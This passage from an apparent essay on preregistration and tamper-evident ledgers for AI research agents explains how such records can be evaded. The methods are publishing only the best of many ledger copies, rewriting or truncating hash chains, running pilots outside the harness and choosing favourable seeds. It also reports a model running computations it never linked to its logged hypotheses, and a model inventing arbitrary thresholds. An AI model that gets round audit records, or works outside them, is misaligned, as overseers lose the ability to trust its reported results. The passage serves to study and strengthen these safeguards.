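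*XScientist* (Luo, 2026) extends the record to plans, failed attempts, reviews and claims, and identifies each by a hash of its content. A correction adds a new item and leaves the old one in place. Luo tested the system's checks on 20 real runs, making six damaged copies of each, for example by altering the code or a reported score. All six kinds of damage affect something already recorded. Luo states that the system cannot recover an event nobody recorded, and that its operator can still alter the underlying storage.

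### Several plans and several ledgers

A harness can prevent an agent from hiding failed plans within a campaign, because the agent doesn't control the ledger. The person who runs the harness can still start another campaign, register it under another name or install a second copy of the software. Anyone can install twenty copies of Zhang's system, run a campaign on each and publish only the ledger from the most successful one. Every hash in that ledger will match, and the trial count will be correct for that copy.

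At a rate of one false discovery in 400 campaigns, and assuming 50 trials a campaign, someone would need about 20,000 trials to get a false discovery through Zhang's full procedure. That number would deter a person testing each idea by hand more than someone using a program, since the system runs its tests on an ordinary processor and its standard setup uses a small language model on a local machine.

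A hash chain exposes any change to an earlier entry, but only if an outsider holds a copy of the latest hash. Otherwise, the operator can change an early entry and recompute every later hash in seconds. The operator can also cut off the end of the chain, because the first thirty entries of a fifty-entry ledger form a valid ledger by themselves. Even an intact chain that an outsider has witnessed from the start shows only what happened in that copy of the harness.

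The hashes used as identifiers in Wong's records prove even less. Each of the 1,445 trials has five, for its proposal, code change, run, score and decision. The harness derives them from the trial's name, so they would be the same whatever the code change contained. Separate hashes cover the code changes themselves.

Readers also need access to the ledger. Anyone can download Wong's and recompute the published rates. Zhang has published the software and one preregistration with its ledger, but the full records of the other campaigns are available only on request. For most of his results, readers have to rely on Zhang's table and his word that it is complete. His word seems credible because the table contains so many failures, but the hashes don't make it more credible unless someone checks them.

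In the May 2026 position paper *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues argue that AI systems doing research should have to register every hypothesis in a central public repository before running any simulation or automated laboratory test. They note that registration would be far less work for software than for people, because the experiment's code could file the plan automatically. Skipping it would then be deliberate. The record of failures could also help train later systems, which currently learn mostly from published successes.

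A central registry would cover different campaigns and different copies of a harness if everyone used it. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that getting people to comply would be hard. Their proposal doesn't include a charge for each plan, so the registry would limit multiple registration only if someone counted similar plans together.

Another result in the same paper suggests that such counting would be difficult. Bisht and colleagues asked twelve models from four providers to propose hypotheses based on published papers. For a set of materials science papers, drawing ten hypotheses from ten different models instead of from a single model raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. Honest agents in different laboratories will therefore often file similar plans. A registry that grouped plans by similarity would wrongly link many of them, and one person's sixteen aliases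 would be hard to distinguish from sixteen separate teams.

### Pilots outside the harness

Zhang's receipt shows that the harness had not opened the holdout for that candidate before a certain point in the ledger, but someone could already have looked at the prices. The holdout covers February to August 2026, and anyone with the market data can test rules on those months in a different program, then submit one that is sure to pass.

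A language model may also have seen the data already. Zhang cites Li and colleagues, who argue that tests on past prices let a model "time travel", because its training text may describe what markets did next. Statistical corrections don't help with this kind of leak. In a study by Gençay that Zhang also cites, a trading rule with hidden access to future prices had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed two standard checks for overfitting.

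The best protection is to register before the data exist, and researchers might register a study for an unreleased language model for the same reason. Zhang's system supports this by hashing the plan and the evaluation code, waiting until the required data arrive, and evaluating each campaign once. In one such campaign, Zhang asks whether the rental price of AI chips predicts changes in analysts' forecasts. The main test has not yet run because the data it needs have not arrived.

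Simulations make pilots easier because running the program is enough to produce data. SlowLab generates its greenhouse sites from a secret seed, and given the same model replies, a campaign gives exactly the same results on another machine. Anyone who knew the seed could therefore rehearse the study. The cost would hardly stop them, since the whole study, including the rerun, took $18.70 in model calls, plus the rental of two servers.

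Ding and Feng dealt with this by keeping the seed secret and publishing a salted hash of it in advance. The salt is a random string that they added to the seed before hashing, so that nobody could find the seed by trying likely numbers. If they reveal the seed and the salt, anyone can confirm that Ding and Feng didn't change them. They plan to keep the seed secret so that future agents can use the same test sites, so outsiders can't yet make this check.

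The hash keeps the seed fixed but can't show how the team chose it. A dishonest team could generate a hundred seeds, run the study on each and publish the hash of the one that gave the most favourable result. Nothing in the paper suggests that Ding and Feng did this. A team could rule out such selection by locking the plan first and then taking the seed from a public source it can't predict or control, such as a later lottery draw.

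Models sometimes run exploratory analyses inside a harness without linking them to a logged hypothesis. In one of Takahara and Mizoguchi's runs, an older model, GPT-4.1, proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached the results to any of them, so the hypothesis log was intact but contained none of the evidence. A harness can keep a record of such work by logging every computation as it starts, as Wong's does for trials.

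Other harnesses rely on labels. Zhang labels one campaign on a prediction market as hypothesis generation because he had already read its data. *Research-Native by Construction* likewise describes a rule that stops exploratory observations from counting towards a project's commitments, since they can't confirm a hypothesis they suggested. The rule is sound but works only if someone labels the exploration correctly, and a pilot run on another machine has no label.

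Timestamps don't expose an unreported pilot either. Luo warns that timestamps in XScientist's records do not establish that a preregistration came before the experiment, and even a trusted timestamp on the plan can't rule out an earlier run elsewhere.

### Loose plans and plans that branch

Fixed vocabularies work best against loose plans. In Zhang's system the same code interprets every proposal, so an author can't decide later what "early in the day" meant or which trades to leave out. The contract also fixes the costs, the minimum number of trades and the pass criteria. In the running example, a similar form would have fields for which saved version of each model to use, how to treat crashed runs and how to score badly formatted answers. The agent's vague sentence about benchmark accuracy would not be a valid entry.

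The drawback is that the agent can't test an idea outside the vocabulary until someone extends the code, and that person has probably seen earlier results. When 56% of one trade's validation profit turned out to come from the rising market, Zhang added a check for market drift to the criteria for that type of trade. This made the test stricter and clearly improved it, but someone could also add a term to suit a pattern they have already noticed. A hash of the vocabulary wouldn't reveal this, because it proves only that the vocabulary stayed the same during a campaign.

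Precision alone isn't enough either, because a precise plan can contain a search. Suppose the agent in the running example files a program that tests all sixteen warm-up variants on fresh models and reports the smallest p-value. This is a single, unambiguous plan with one hash, but it still gives a false positive 56% of the time. Zhang's form rules this out because it allows only one condition and one trade. The condition can contain an "or", but the rule still produces a single record of profits, which is tested only once. A harness that accepts any program as a plan would have to calculate the false-positive rate of the whole program, for instance by running it many times on data with no effect.

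Branching rules are harmless if the branch depends only on data separate from the test data. Ding and Feng had a fixed rule for choosing how widely their optimiser would search at first. It picked 15%, 25% or 35% of each setting's range, whichever scored best on the development sites. The rule picked 15% with the software error and 35% after the correction, but neither choice used the test sites. A plan that allowed a second test whenever the first one failed would need a multiplicity correction, like the one Ding and Feng registered for their seven main tests.

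Requiring precision can also produce meaningless numbers. *Research-Native by Construction* describes a check that required a numerical threshold for every hypothesis. For a historical question with nothing to measure, the model made up a rule that a gap of 30 years would weaken the hypothesis and a gap of 20 years would refute it. The harness now requires either a source for each threshold or a condition in words. The agent satisfies a condition in words by marking it as met and attaching evidence, and a reviewing model judges the quality of that evidence. Conditions in words are sensible for history, but they bring back much of the freedom that a numerical threshold removes.

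Authors also keep some freedom in how they describe a result. Zhang's rule for selling spreads on SPY failed its drift check because the lower bound on the remaining profit was slightly below zero in both periods. He did not change the criterion or promote the rule, but he concludes that the profit from such trades is real and mostly not due to the rising market. The campaign's frozen criteria don't support that conclusion, which is his own reading of a failed test. It may still be true, since the average was positive in both periods and the trade behaved similarly on QQQ.
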